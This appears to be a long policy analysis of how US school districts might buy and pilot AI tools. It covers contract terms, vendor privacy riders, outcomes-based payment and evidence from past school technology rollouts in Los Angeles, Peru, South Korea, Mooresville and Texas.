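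Lake and Haderlein compare AI with electricity. Factories first used electricity to make their buildings brighter and safer, and the large gains in productivity came later, when owners reorganised the work. They argue that schools are still at the lightbulb stage because they use AI to speed up grading and lesson planning but keep the same timetables, staffing and grade levels. They warn that the chance to do more "is quickly passing us by".

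The interviews cannot show how common these views are. Lake and Haderlein found people through other interviewees and chose them for their knowledge of AI, and almost all of them saw a clear role for it in schools. The Overdeck Family Foundation paid for the work. The analysis is still useful because people who favored AI were so critical of how schools buy it. "Funders are WAY too focused on tools," one said. Another thought the worst idea was to install tools that reinforce the way schools already work.

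CRPE's first recommendation is therefore to spend on people. Districts would hire AI experts, set up teams to plan and carry out changes, train principals and senior officials, and use fewer, better tools. CRPE agrees here with the Federation of American Scientists, which wants proof of readiness before federal money goes out. The electricity comparison does favour some early buying, since CRPE calls the lightbulb a precondition for imagining the rest. But a long contract for software built around today's timetable could make the timetable harder to change.

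Nicole Barnes, the lead author of a September American Psychological Association report on education technology, rejects the idea that schools must keep up. She told Oliveira that schools need not let the market "set the speed of childhood" and can stop to ask what a tool does, what learning it protects and what risks it brings. Some parents are harsher, saying in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026) that schools are experimenting on children with unproven technology.

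CRPE's argument is stronger for older students. A child in second grade this year will finish high school in 2037, and nobody knows what AI products workers will use then, though reading well and knowing some history will probably still help. A student in eleventh grade will be looking for work or starting college in 2028. New York's pause takes account of this difference, since it stops at eighth grade and, as Ross notes, allows controlled pilots in high schools. Los Angeles has restricted students in every grade, including those about to leave.

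### Boom or crash

Alex Kotran, who runs aiEDU, argues in *A practical guide to the looming(?) AI bubble* (2026) that waiting fails whether or not the boom in AI investment ends. Some district leaders may hope that the end of the boom would make the decision unnecessary.

Kotran estimates that labour savings alone could justify investors' spending on AI only if it replaced between 15% and 33% of all US labour income within about five years. Goldman Sachs forecasts a much slower change, with about 15 million workers displaced over a decade. If the investors are right, today's students will face the fastest change in work in history. Otherwise, investment will stop and a recession will probably follow.

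AI would still be available after a crash. Google, Microsoft and Meta could survive it and buy up failing rivals, and anyone can already download capable models and run them. Kotran expects the recession to make things worse for young workers. According to the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, 88% of the routine jobs lost since the mid-1980s disappeared within twelve months of a recession. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found that after the 2008 crash, employers in the worst-hit cities asked for more skills and continued to do so after the recovery. Schools would also lose state money, and district leaders who had waited would feel vindicated and cut AI training first.

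Kotran says there is no third possibility in which "everyone calms down and nothing changes", but a reader who replied to the essay suggested one. Investment might shrink slowly, as it did in Japan after 1990, and AI might turn out to be an impressive tool, like the spreadsheet, without transforming the economy as electricity did. Schools would then have time to adapt, and a year's delay would do much less harm than Kotran supposes. AI's progress during 2026 makes this outcome look less likely, but useful technology can still take a long time to change workplaces.

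Kotran argues for teacher readiness, though the argument is often easy to mistake for a case for large contracts. Kotran wants trained teachers, active learning and real projects in every classroom, and asks philanthropists to pay for them while teachers, unions and parents still agree on the need. aiEDU works on this, so it could benefit from the funding. Kotran does not object to spending on staff first, only to spending nothing.

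The possibility of a crash is also a reason not to sign a long contract now. Kotran expects a crash to make AI cheaper, just as the unused fibre-optic cable of the 1990s later made online video cheap to deliver. A district with a five-year agreement could still be paying pre-crash prices during a recession, when its budget is tighter. Some training could be lost too, because districts lay off teachers in a recession, but the teachers who stayed could use whatever AI tools had become cheaper.

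## The case for small pilots and contracts that can be ended

A district that fears paying pre-crash prices in the fourth year of a contract can sign for one year. People who favour this middle course think most districts could sensibly buy one tool for one problem and try it in a few classrooms under a contract they can leave, an option they say the dispute between buying and waiting overlooks. Many of them also want trained staff. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, proposes both readiness tests and pilots (small, time-limited trials) before states adopt AI tools widely.

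### Sumner County, step by step

Sumner County, near Nashville, has 30,200 students in 52 schools, according to AccuTrain's *How a Tennessee District Is Using AI to Close Literacy Gaps*. Its middle-school reading scores had stopped rising. Scott Langford, who runs the district, wanted to know whether AI could give students feedback during a lesson and show teachers who was stuck in time to help. "You have to identify what you need," he said, adding that most products don't do much for students.

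The district chose Coursemojo, an AI tool for literacy that students use in ordinary English lessons, and tried it for five days in one sixth-grade classroom. Five days is too short to change reading scores, but it is long enough to show whether the feedback makes sense to eleven-year-olds and whether the teacher wants to keep using the tool. If the trial had failed, Sumner would have lost a week.

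In 2024–25 the district extended the trial to half of its sixth-grade classrooms, which let it measure results. LXD Research (2025) compared six schools that used Coursemojo with six that did not, surveyed teachers and students, and interviewed the district's leaders. The share of Coursemojo students who met the state's standard rose from 37% to 45%, while the share in classrooms without the tool stayed flat, according to the Michael & Susan Dell Foundation, a charity that funds education.

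Coursemojo's *Sumner County Schools Using AI Teaching Assistant Post Strong English Language Arts* (2026), a press release, reports the same eight-point gain but compares it with flat results for the whole grade. The two comparisons cannot both be right, because if half the grade had gained eight points and the other half nothing, the whole grade would have gained about four.

An outside rating gives a smaller effect. Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates school programmes against the tiers of evidence in federal law, reports 2,045 students in the study and an effect size of 0.09. Effect sizes measure differences in standard deviations so that studies using different tests can be compared. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.09 would lift a 37% pass rate to a little over 40%, less than half the gain in the press release. The site rates the evidence "moderate". The study was a quasi-experiment,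 meaning it had a comparison group but did not assign schools by lottery, so the six pilot schools may have differed from the others in ways that helped them.

Sumner then extended Coursemojo to all its middle-school grades in 2025–26, which left it without a comparison group. The company's later analysis, which it calls preliminary, relies on differences in how much schools used the tool, and links "strong implementation" to better scores. But a school that uses a new tool faithfully is probably also well run, and might have improved anyway.

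The trial also compared Coursemojo only with ordinary lessons, so it cannot show whether a reading coach would have done more for the same money. Nor does Sequeira's account mention any result that would have made Sumner stop. Still, the district identified its problem before it met a vendor and spent little until it had some evidence. San Diego's board approved its AI grading tool without doing either.

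### Terms that keep a purchase reversible

A small pilot can still lead to a contract that is hard to leave. Six terms reduce that risk.

| Contract term | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| One-year term, with no automatic renewal | Paying for years for a product that disappoints or that better ones overtake |
| Payment in arrears (after the service, not before it) | Losing the money if the vendor fails or does not deliver |
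| Exit without penalty | Having to keep a product that works as promised but does not help |
| Return and deletion of data | Losing records on leaving, or leaving copies behind |
| Notice when the underlying model changes | Using a different product from the one the district tested |
| No training on student data | Students' work shaping a commercial model, which deleting the files would not undo |

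A one-year contract usually costs more per year because the district gives up the discount for a longer term. Suppose a product costs $100,000 a year and the vendor offers 15% off for a three-year contract. Three years would cost $255,000 under the long contract and $300,000 under one-year contracts, but a district that signs for one year and then drops the product spends only $100,000. If the district will either leave after one year or stay for all three, one-year contracts are cheaper on average when the chance of leaving is above about 23%. Few districts buying a new kind of AI product could justify a much lower estimate.

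Payment in arrears would have mattered in Los Angeles, where the chatbot's vendor went bankrupt. A district that has paid in advance has to try to recover its money alongside the other creditors. But young companies need cash, so requiring payment in arrears may drive away small vendors and leave a district with only the largest ones.

A right to exit without penalty lets a district leave because it is disappointed with the product, which a non-appropriation clause may not allow. Requiring the vendor to give notice of a model change protects the value of the pilot. If the vendor replaces the model behind its tutor in October to save money, last spring's results are for a product that no longer exists.

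### The teachers' union and Microsoft

A district can now borrow some of this wording from a privacy and safety agreement with Microsoft, which the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with almost 1.9 million members, announced in September 2026. Microsoft signed it with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training centre. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the union set up the academy in 2025 through a $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union therefore negotiated with a company that helps to pay for its own project, but the agreement is stricter than most vendors' standard terms.

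The agreement is a rider, a set of extra contract terms. Since 1 November any district has been able to add it to a Microsoft contract without renegotiating the rest, K-12 Dive reported. The district can then enforce the terms itself. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) bars Microsoft from training AI models on student or teacher data, except to improve specific safety and security features, such as those that detect a risk of self-harm. The district can export its data free at any time. Microsoft must delete the data within 180 days of a request, report a data breach within 72 hours, and give notice of material changes to how the AI works. It may not offer chatbots that simulate friendship.

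The rider supplies the terms on data, training and model changes. It does not shorten a contract or delay payment, and a district can end its agreement mainly when Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. A district that wants to leave because the product is useless needs a separate exit clause.

The rider's definitions also limit it to AI products designed mainly for education, leaving out general-purpose office, search and workplace tools even when schools use them. It may therefore not protect a teacher who drafts a letter about a child in an ordinary office assistant. Microsoft may also use "telemetry", usage data with identifying details removed, to improve its products, though not to train generative models. Sparks points out that AI can sometimes identify people from scattered facts, such as a disability mentioned in one file and a family holiday in another, although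 nobody has yet tested this on student data. The agreement lasts two years, and Microsoft can withdraw on 60 days' notice, so a district has good reason to write the protections into its own contract.

Anthropic signed its version of the AI safety and privacy pact with teachers unions in November. It applies automatically to existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, Anthropic's assistant for educators, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026). Teachers can also sign up for the assistant on their own for free. Anthropic acknowledged in August that a teacher who uploads student work without the district's approval might break federal privacy law, Sparks reports. The union was still negotiating with OpenAI in September. Google, the biggest supplier of technology to American schools, is not one of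 the two signatories.

Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that about two dozen districts have told Microsoft they are interested. The country has roughly 13,000 districts. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn parent who campaigned for New York's pause, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that failed to deal with parents' worries about learning and well-being. Her criticism is too harsh on the privacy terms, which a district can enforce in court. But she is right about learning, because none of the ten principles requires a company to show that students learn anything from its product. Even Michael Mulgrew, whose New York union helped to announce the agreement, still supports the city's pause and wants trained teachers to examine AI materials before the pause ends.

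### Questions for the vendor

The questions that Noguera and Irfan want districts to ask before signing or renewing start with learning. They fall into four groups: learning and cognition, teaching, equity and access, and vendor accountability. Pedro Noguera is also dean of the University of Southern California's education school, and a report from the USC Rossier School of Education contains a longer list by Noguera and three colleagues. Under the same four headings, its main questions are:

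- Learning and cognition: Which mental processes does the product support, and which does it weaken? How much testing did the company do before launch, and has anyone outside the company checked the results?
- Teaching: Does the product make teaching better? Did educators help to design it, and what support will teachers get?
- Equity and access: Which students is it for? How does the company deal with bias, accessibility and unequal effects on different groups?
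- Vendor accountability: Who is liable if the AI goes wrong? Will the company store students' work, train on it or sell it? Which underlying model does the product use, and why? Can the district leave at any time without penalty?

Some of these questions are much better than others. Any salesperson will say that the product improves teaching, but few will have a ready answer to the question from Kenneth Yates, a specialist in instructional design, about which mental processes it weakens. The requests for outside validation and for access to the district's own raw data are also good, because they let somebody check whether the company delivers. The list does not ask how long the contract runs or when the district pays, so a district should add both questions.

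### Paying for results

An outcomes-based contract makes part of the payment depend on agreed student results. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US Department of Education to prefer such contracts for federally funded AI, with at least 40% of the contract's value tied to those results. The vendor would receive a base payment for helping schools use the product and earn the rest as students met their targets.

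On a $500,000 contract with 40% at risk, the vendor receives $300,000 whatever the results, and the other $200,000 depends on meeting targets. If that part is paid proportionally, a vendor that meets half its targets earns $100,000 of it, for a total of $400,000. If the contract pays the $200,000 only when the vendor meets every target, the same vendor earns $300,000 in total.

How much the vendor earns depends heavily on how the contract defines a target. If the $200,000 at risk covers 2,000 students, the vendor could earn $100 for each one who meets the state's reading standard. In a district like Sumner, where 37% would have met it anyway, the vendor would earn $74,000 even if the product had no effect. With Sumner's effect size of 0.09, the vendor would earn about $81,000. The improvement in reading would therefore add about $7,000 to the vendor's payment on a $500,000 contract.

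A growth target helps only partly, since students also improve without the product. In Aldine, a district outside Houston, the pass rate in 25 sixth-grade classrooms that used Coursemojo rose from 50% to 62%, roughly double the growth in other classrooms, according to the Dell Foundation. About half of the improvement would presumably have happened anyway. A fair contract would pay for the difference between students with the product and similar students without it, but that requires a comparison group. Such a contract is also hard to combine with the Federation's wish to pay for each student's achievement, because nobody can observe how a given child would have done without the product.

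Evidence that these contracts work is thin. The Federation's memo cites no trial of them. Aldine does have an outcomes-based agreement with Coursemojo, and Coursemojo's *Aldine ISD Middle Schools Show Strong Reading Growth on 2026 STAAR Assessment* reports that schools with the tool outperformed comparison schools in grades 6, 7 and 8. But Coursemojo is reporting on its own product, and the results cannot show that the payment terms made any difference. In a federal experiment in the 1970–71 school year, the Office of Economic Opportunity paid six companies by results to teach reading and mathematics in 18 districts. Their students did no better overall than similar students in ordinary classes. Those companies taught the lessons themselves, so the experiment is only loosely comparable to software contracts.

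The case for such contracts is therefore mainly that they move part of the loss from the district to the vendor when a product fails, which is useful even if they never raise scores. But the Federation also wants contracts to set minimum duties for both sides, so a district whose teachers don't use the product enough may still have to pay. It also wants districts to try solving problems with the vendor before ending a contract, which could delay the exit that the middle position depends on.

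### Why a pilot rarely ends in a no

New tools tend to look better in pilots because keen teachers volunteer, the vendor answers their emails within the hour, and students enjoy the novelty. These conditions don't last once the tool reaches every classroom. Sumner's schools varied in how much they used Coursemojo once it spread.

A small pilot is also a poor way to measure a tool's effect on learning. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, a district would need to randomly assign about 3,900 students, half of them to the tool. Adjusting for the previous year's scores might halve that number, but it would rise again because students in the same school resemble one another. Two classes of 25 could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, far larger than school software normally produces. A pilot in a few classrooms can reveal that a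 tool misreads English learners or crashes on old laptops, but a small district has to rely on research from elsewhere to judge the tool's effect on learning.

When a pilot disappoints, someone has to reject the tool, usually the same people who chose it. Districts are bad at this. Tracy Weeks of Instructure told Sequeira that they had done "a lot of digital hoarding", and a policy of many small purchases could add to the problem. A district can reduce the risk by choosing the pilot classrooms by lottery, including a few reluctant teachers, and writing down in advance what result would end the trial. The contract should also expire unless the board votes to renew it, so that forgotten products are dropped.

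Small districts have a harder time negotiating because a large vendor has little reason to rewrite its contract for a customer with 800 students. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges in its procurement memo that many districts cannot negotiate protections against lock-in, and it wants states to provide technical help. The union's rider helps small districts because Microsoft has to offer the same protections to a district of any size.

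But even ready-made terms need staff to use them. Under the rider, Microsoft has to confirm in writing that it has deleted data, and provide documents on the privacy risks of new features, only if the district asks. A superintendent with several other duties may never ask. Outcomes-based contracts take far more work, because someone has to choose the targets, find a comparison group and argue with the vendor over the results. A district with nobody to do that would probably be better off with a one-year licence, the rider and a set date for deciding whether to stop.

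## What earlier school technology rollouts showed

People who want districts to train staff first often argue that technology schools bought in bulk in the past failed when it reached classrooms before teachers were ready. The Federation of American Scientists blames more than a decade of poor results on the way schools introduced technology, not on the technology itself. Large programmes in Los Angeles, Peru and South Korea appear to support this, and programmes in North Carolina and Texas that gave teachers more help had better results. But the two groups of programmes differed in much more than training, and only some of the studies measured learning.

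### iPads in Los Angeles

In June 2013 the Los Angeles school board approved a contract with Apple for the first phase of a plan to give an iPad to every teacher and to all of the district's roughly 640,000 students. The first phase cost $50 million and covered 47 schools, and the whole plan would have cost $1.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New report finds ongoing iPad and technology problems at L.A. Unified* (2015). The iPads came with a digital curriculum from the publisher Pearson, which added about $200 per device for a three-year licence. Herold's *Pearson to Pay L.A. Schools $6.5 Million Over Botched Digital Curriculum* (2015) reports that the district bought this curriculum and sent it to schools while it was far from complete.

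The district left itself almost no time to learn from the first phase. It handed out the first iPads in August 2013. It planned to start the second phase in January 2014 and reach all its remaining schools by the end of that year. The board did not ask for an independent evaluation until November 2013. *Evaluation of the Common Core Technology Project* (Margolin, Haynes and colleagues, 2014) reported the first results in September 2014, a month after the district had stopped buying through the Apple contract.

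Apple and Pearson trained teachers for two or three days at the start of the school year. According to district records, 566 of the 1,344 staff who received an iPad (42%) completed a course. Staff at five schools told the evaluators that Pearson's sessions did not work because the curriculum they were supposed to learn was unfinished. The district also hired 14 facilitators to help teachers use the iPads in lessons, but the facilitators spent most of their time handing out and fixing devices.

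The source of the money made this worse because the district bought the iPads with school construction bonds, and the committee overseeing the bonds made clear that they could not pay for teacher training. The facilitators could therefore offer teaching support only to each school's leadership team. Delaying the iPad purchase would not have let Los Angeles spend that money on training its staff, which is a supposed benefit of delay.

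In May 2014 the evaluators visited 245 classrooms in 19 schools, 15 of which belonged to the programme. They saw iPads in use in 48% of the programme's classrooms, but saw the Pearson curriculum in use in only one classroom. Teachers who used technology with the whole class mostly used it like an overhead projector. Several schools had put their iPads away by late spring, so these figures may understate use earlier in the year.

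In August 2014 the Los Angeles schools superintendent, John Deasy, halted the district's iPad contract after reports that he had exchanged many emails with Apple and Pearson before the bidding began, Education Week reported. By April 2015 the district had paid Apple almost $73.7 million for 120,400 iPads, according to *L.A. Demands Refund for iPad-Based Curricula* (Molnar, 2015). Pearson later paid back $6.45 million, about 9% of that sum. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that the FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts and ended its inquiry without charges. That article is about the June 2026 resignation of a later superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, whose AI chatbot had collapsed in 2024.

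The programme continued on a smaller scale. In its second year, the district doubled the number of facilitators to 28 and ran five workshops, which staff still considered too few. Margolin, Heppen and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of LAUSD's Instructional Technology Initiative*, noticed that some of the schools making the most progress had received their devices late. They suggest that in a few cases the extra time to plan together may have helped. This is the best evidence from Los Angeles for preparing staff first, but it comes from a handful of schools, and the same delays discouraged other teachers from committing to the iPads. Schools with strong principals also tended to overcome the other barriers.

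The district then tried something close to the readiness test that the Federation of American Scientists now proposes. Schools had to show they were prepared before they got devices for 2015–16. The district had planned to distribute some 70,000 devices that year. By early September, one school had met the requirement and received its iPads, and five more were about a week away, the Los Angeles Times reported.

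Nobody found out whether students learned more or less. Margolin and colleagues dropped their question about student outcomes because the programme kept changing. Los Angeles wasted money, and its teachers barely used the lessons it had bought, but these failures of purchasing and use may not have affected test scores.

### One laptop per child in Peru

The evidence on learning from Peru is much better because researchers chose by lottery which schools received laptops, so other differences between the schools are likely to average out. The laptops came from One Laptop per Child, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a team designed a cheap, sturdy computer for children in poor regions. Peru acquired about 902,000 of them at roughly $200 each, or some $180 million in total. At the time, it was spending about $438 a year on each primary-school pupil.

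Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012), in *Technology and Child Development*, compared 209 rural schools that received the laptops with 110 that did not, about 15 months after the programme began. The laptop schools had 1.18 computers per student and the others had 0.12. In the previous week, 82% of students in the laptop schools had used a computer at school, compared with 26% in the others. The average effect on mathematics and language scores was 0.003 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.055. The laptops made no visible difference to scores, but the data would also fit a true gain or loss of about 0.1 standard deviations.

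A more precise follow-up, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), tracked 531 other schools from the same original lottery until 2019. It ruled out gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations on second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016. The laptops had no effect on whether students eventually finished primary or secondary school or went to university. Students in laptop schools were about two percentage points less likely to finish primary school on time, but that could be chance. The government gave some laptops to the comparison schools from 2011, but the results were the same for the earlier years, when the gap in laptops was wider.

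Peru's government planned a 40-hour course for every teacher, far longer than the one in Los Angeles. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2013 survey of 140 schools. About 63% of teachers in the laptop schools said they had been trained to use the laptops, compared with 28% in the comparison schools. More than a third of the teachers in the programme had therefore missed the course or forgotten it. On average, teachers in the laptop schools were also no better than those in the comparison schools at using the laptops, ordinary computers or the internet.

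Even a well-trained teacher would have had little to work with. The government loaded the laptops with about 200 e-books and 39 applications, including Tetris, Sudoku and programs for making music. Cristia and colleagues suggest that the laptops may have failed because none of the software directly taught the mathematics or language curriculum, and teachers had no clear instructions on which activities to use for which lessons. Hardly any of the schools had internet access.

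Another study from Peru suggests that schools may also need time to benefit from new technology. Lakdawala and co-authors, whose results Cueto and colleagues summarise, followed schools after they were connected to the internet. Second-graders scored 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations higher after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 higher after five. These schools were not chosen by lottery, so the estimates are less secure. But if schools improve by using a tool, a district that waits also postpones the improvement.

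### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea is the closest of these cases to the current dispute because the product was AI and the government planned to spend heavily on training teachers. The administration of Yoon Suk Yeol wanted schools to use AI digital textbooks, which adapt exercises to each student, from March 2025, starting with English, mathematics and computing in some grades. The education ministry aimed to train all teachers in digital technology by 2025 and set aside $760 million over three years to do so, according to World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025). That is roughly $1,500 for each of the country's half a million or so teachers. The ministry also responded to criticism by holding back textbooks for Korean and home economics and delaying those for science and social studies until 2027.

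In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly voted to reclassify AI textbooks as supplementary materials, which schools would not have to adopt. Asia Business Daily's *50 Days Until School Starts... AI Textbooks 'Lost Their Way'* reported that the subscription fee and the textbooks' legal status were still unknown. The government then vetoed the bill but gave up its planned national mandate and let each school decide. About 30% of schools adopted the textbooks, according to AACRAO's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*.

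Whether a school used AI textbooks depended heavily on where it was. In Daegu, a conservative city that had voted strongly for Yoon, 98% of schools used one in at least one subject, compared with 8% in more liberal Sejong, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education*. Differences in teacher readiness alone surely don't explain a gap that large.

Yoon had declared martial law in December 2024 and lost office the following April. On 4 August 2025 the Assembly passed a second law, which limits textbooks to printed books and e-books and excludes "learning support software using intelligent information technology", as quoted in The Star's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks* (2025). Schools could still use the products as supplementary materials, but the government no longer had a legal basis for funding them. Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded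 to 'Materials'* forecast that subscription fees would rise from around 50,000 won to around 100,000 won (about $70) and that use would fall to 2–3%. Use fell less than forecast. In October 2025 the technology news site Rest of World reported that about half of the schools that had signed up had dropped out.

South Korea's AI textbooks kept their official status for about one semester, too short a time to show whether students learned more with them. Yoo (2025), in *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters*, reports that supporters of the law that ended this status saw it as a necessary pause after a hasty launch, while critics thought it wasted a large investment. Teachers had little chance to prepare because the government ran the training and the launch at almost the same time, but it's hard to blame a shortage of money for training. The textbooks lost their status mainly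 because the party that had promoted them lost power. A US district faces a smaller version of this risk whenever it signs a contract that will outlast its superintendent.

### Mooresville and Texas

Mooresville, a district of about 5,800 students north of Charlotte, North Carolina, did nearly everything that advocates of training staff first recommend. Starting in 2007, it tested its network, trained its teachers and let them try out laptops. The first students got laptops in August 2008, at the high school and one intermediate school, and a year later every student from fourth to twelfth grade had one. The programme cost about $1 per student per day, including training but not the network, according to *One-To-One Technology and Student Outcomes* (Hull and Duch, 2017). The district paid for it partly by buying fewer printed textbooks and closing computer labs.

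Newspapers celebrated when the share of Mooresville students who reached the state standard rose from 73% to 88%. But scores in neighbouring counties, which had not given every student a laptop, rose by about the same amount, according to The Hechinger Report's *Putting an ed tech darling in context*. Hull and Duch used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the neighbouring districts from the change in Mooresville, and estimated that the laptops had close to no effect in the first three years.

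After four to five years, Mooresville's mathematics scores were 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations above what the neighbours' trend would predict, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile. Reading scores also improved but were back in line with the neighbours' by the fifth year. The laptops did not help the poorest students. Between 2008 and 2011, students' daily time reading books fell by more than four minutes, to about 40 minutes, while it rose by two minutes in the neighbouring counties.

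Hull and Duch do not try to identify which part of the programme worked, because they lacked information on how teachers and students used the laptops. Hull plausibly credits careful planning and a lot of training, but Mooresville also had a committed superintendent and relatively few poor families. Mooresville is also a single district, so anything else that happened there after 2008 could account for part of the gain.

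Texas tried a similar package in more places. The Technology Immersion Pilot gave middle schools a laptop for every student and teacher, wireless internet, lesson and assessment materials, teacher training, and continuing technical and teaching support. The state put more than $20 million of federal money into it, according to Shapley, Sheehan and colleagues, who helped evaluate it. The Texas Education Agency's *Evaluation of the Texas Technology Immersion Pilot* puts the cost of the packages at about $1,100 to $1,600 per student. Researchers compared the pilot schools with a similar number of non-participating middle schools over four years, from 2004–05 to 2007–08.

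In Texas, mathematics scores were 0.16 standard deviations higher after two years and 0.20 higher after three, while reading scores did not change, according to Hull and Duch's summary. The mathematics gain was close to Mooresville's but came sooner. However, some schools did not carry out the programme as designed, and restricted how students could use laptops outside school. Margolin and colleagues, who reviewed the Texas work to put Los Angeles in perspective, report that even with good equipment and support, students mostly used the laptops to look things up and type, and teachers used them for attendance and grades. Schools also had to compete for the grants, which favours those with energetic principals.

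### Laptop programmes on average

*Learning in One-to-One Laptop Environments* (Zheng, Warschauer and colleagues, 2016) pooled ten studies of programmes that gave every student a laptop. The average gains were about 0.16 standard deviations in both English and mathematics, 0.20 in writing and 0.25 in science. Mooresville and Texas therefore look fairly typical in mathematics, and Peru looks like the exception.

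Results varied widely around the average. Mark Warschauer, a co-author, has not found a consistent link between laptop programmes and higher test scores, according to EducationNC's *Amplifier or distractor*. The same article cites a 2015 report by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, on school technology and the test scores of 15-year-olds in 31 countries and economies. Countries that had invested heavily in school technology showed no appreciable improvement. Countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to establish the effect of laptops, but it makes a large effect from equipment alone unlikely.

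In *Oversold and Underused* (2001), Larry Cuban, a Stanford education historian and former superintendent, studied schools in Silicon Valley, where computers were plentiful. Most teachers rarely used them in lessons, and those who did use them mostly kept teaching as they had before. Los Angeles teachers did much the same in 2014 when they used new equipment in place of an overhead projector.

People who favour training first often cite Larry Cuban's *Oversold and Underused*, but the book only partly supports them. Many of the teachers he studied were comfortable with computers and used them at home to prepare lessons. Cuban thought they were responding sensibly to unreliable machines and a school day of short periods and many students, which workshops don't change. His argument is closer to that of the Center on Reinventing Public Education, which thinks schools will get little from AI until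 they reorganise their timetables and staffing.

### The 65% of licences that nobody uses

The argument that districts buy more than they can use is now based largely on the 65% estimate cited by the Federation of American Scientists. The estimate's origin is uncertain, but the closest match is a 2019 analysis by Glimpse K12, which sold districts a service for tracking their spending. The company examined about $2 billion of school spending and reported that 67% of software licences went unused.

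That is a weak basis for a national statistic because the company was selling a product to districts worried about waste, and its records did not come from a random sample of districts. The figure also predates generative AI and comes from before the pandemic, when schools used much less software.

Even an accurate figure would be hard to interpret, because an unused licence is not always wasted money. A school with 1,000 students might want a reading program for the 350 who are behind. If the vendor charges one price for the whole school, the district might get 1,000 licences and use 350. It would leave 65% of them unused but may still have paid a fair price. A licence can also count as used because a student logged in once. A district needs to know the cost for each student who uses a product often enough to benefit.

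The Federation's second figure comes closer to this. It cites a comment to Education Week that only 5% of students use education technology products enough for them to have an effect. A 2024 Education Next article by Laurence Holt made the number well known. Holt pointed out that vendors' studies of mathematics programs often reported good results for students who used them as recommended, but only about 5% did. Those students probably differed from the rest in motivation and prior achievement, so the studies cannot show that the other 95% would gain as much by using the programs more. They also do not show that teacher training would increase the share of students who use the programs as recommended.

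Schools buy a lot of software that hardly anyone uses, as Instructure's count of thousands of available tools also suggests. But the 65% figure is not a sound basis for calculating savings.

### What the cases prove

The five programmes compare as follows.

| Programme | Scale and cost | Teacher training | How researchers judged it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles iPads, from 2013 | 47 schools at first; almost $73.7 million for 120,400 iPads by April 2015 | Two or three days; 42% of staff with iPads completed it | Classroom visits, interviews and device records | Teachers rarely used the Pearson lessons; no measure of learning |
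| Peru's laptops, studied from 2009 | About 902,000 laptops at roughly $200 each | 40 hours planned; many teachers reported none | Lottery, with follow-up to 2019 | No gain in test scores |
| South Korea's AI textbooks, 2025 | About 30% of schools | $760 million over three years, for all teachers | No measure of learning before the law changed | Lost textbook status after about one semester |
| Mooresville laptops, from 2008 | 5,800 students; about $1 per student per day | Began a year before students got laptops, and continued | Comparison with neighbouring districts | Mathematics up 0.15–0.17 SD after four to five years |
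| Texas laptops, 2004–08 | More than 20 middle schools; $1,100–1,600 per student | Part of the package, with continuing support | Comparison with similar schools | Mathematics up 0.16–0.20 SD after two to three years; reading unchanged |

Each failure in the table has at least one good explanation other than a lack of training, so the table alone doesn't show that training makes the difference. Los Angeles bought an unfinished curriculum from Pearson through a contract that the FBI later investigated. Peru's laptops had no software for the subjects on the test. South Korea's textbooks depended on President Yoon, who lost office. Better-trained teachers would have helped with some of these problems, but not with the unfinished curriculum or Yoon's removal.

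The better results also have other explanations. Texas schools applied to take part, and Mooresville's leaders had chosen the programme and stayed with it for years. Both places spent on equipment, materials and people at the same time, so any of these, or the combination, could have produced the gains. Their preparation may mostly reflect competent management, and well-managed districts would probably have got more from any purchase.

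To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give every school in a study the same technology and randomly choose which schools also got serious training. None of the five programmes did this. Trials of coaching come closer, although most of them don't involve technology.

The claim that deployment fails when it outruns readiness can be tested only if someone measures readiness beforehand. If "not ready" simply means that the programme went badly, the claim is true by definition. Peru and South Korea were fairly well prepared on paper. Both had planned to train every teacher, and a federal official who saw only their plans might have judged them ready. But Peru's training taught teachers nothing measurable, and only testing them afterwards would have shown this.

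Earlier rollouts support a narrower version of the claim, that handing out a product and a short course is not enough and that a district should not expand a programme faster than it can discover what has gone wrong. Los Angeles would have learned from one school, in a single semester, that Pearson's lessons were unfinished. Instead, it had planned to reach every school before an evaluator could report. This supports small pilots at least as much as training staff first.

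The cases do not support a long delay. Mooresville bought laptops for staff before students, so its teachers could practise on them during about a year of preparation. The facilitators in Los Angeles had far more trouble because the students' devices arrived along with the training. Even with its preparation, Mooresville's gains took about four years to appear, and a district that spent those years waiting for better evidence would have had no results to evaluate.

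### From laptops to AI

Some of these problems came from hardware. Los Angeles struggled with weak wireless networks, lost devices, dead batteries and thousands of Apple accounts. Its evaluators judged that 40% of elementary schools lacked enough bandwidth. Most US districts now have networks and a device for each student, largely because of the pandemic. An AI product runs on what they already own, so it should be far easier to install than 120,000 iPads, and the facilitators who spent 2013 fixing equipment could spend more time in lessons.

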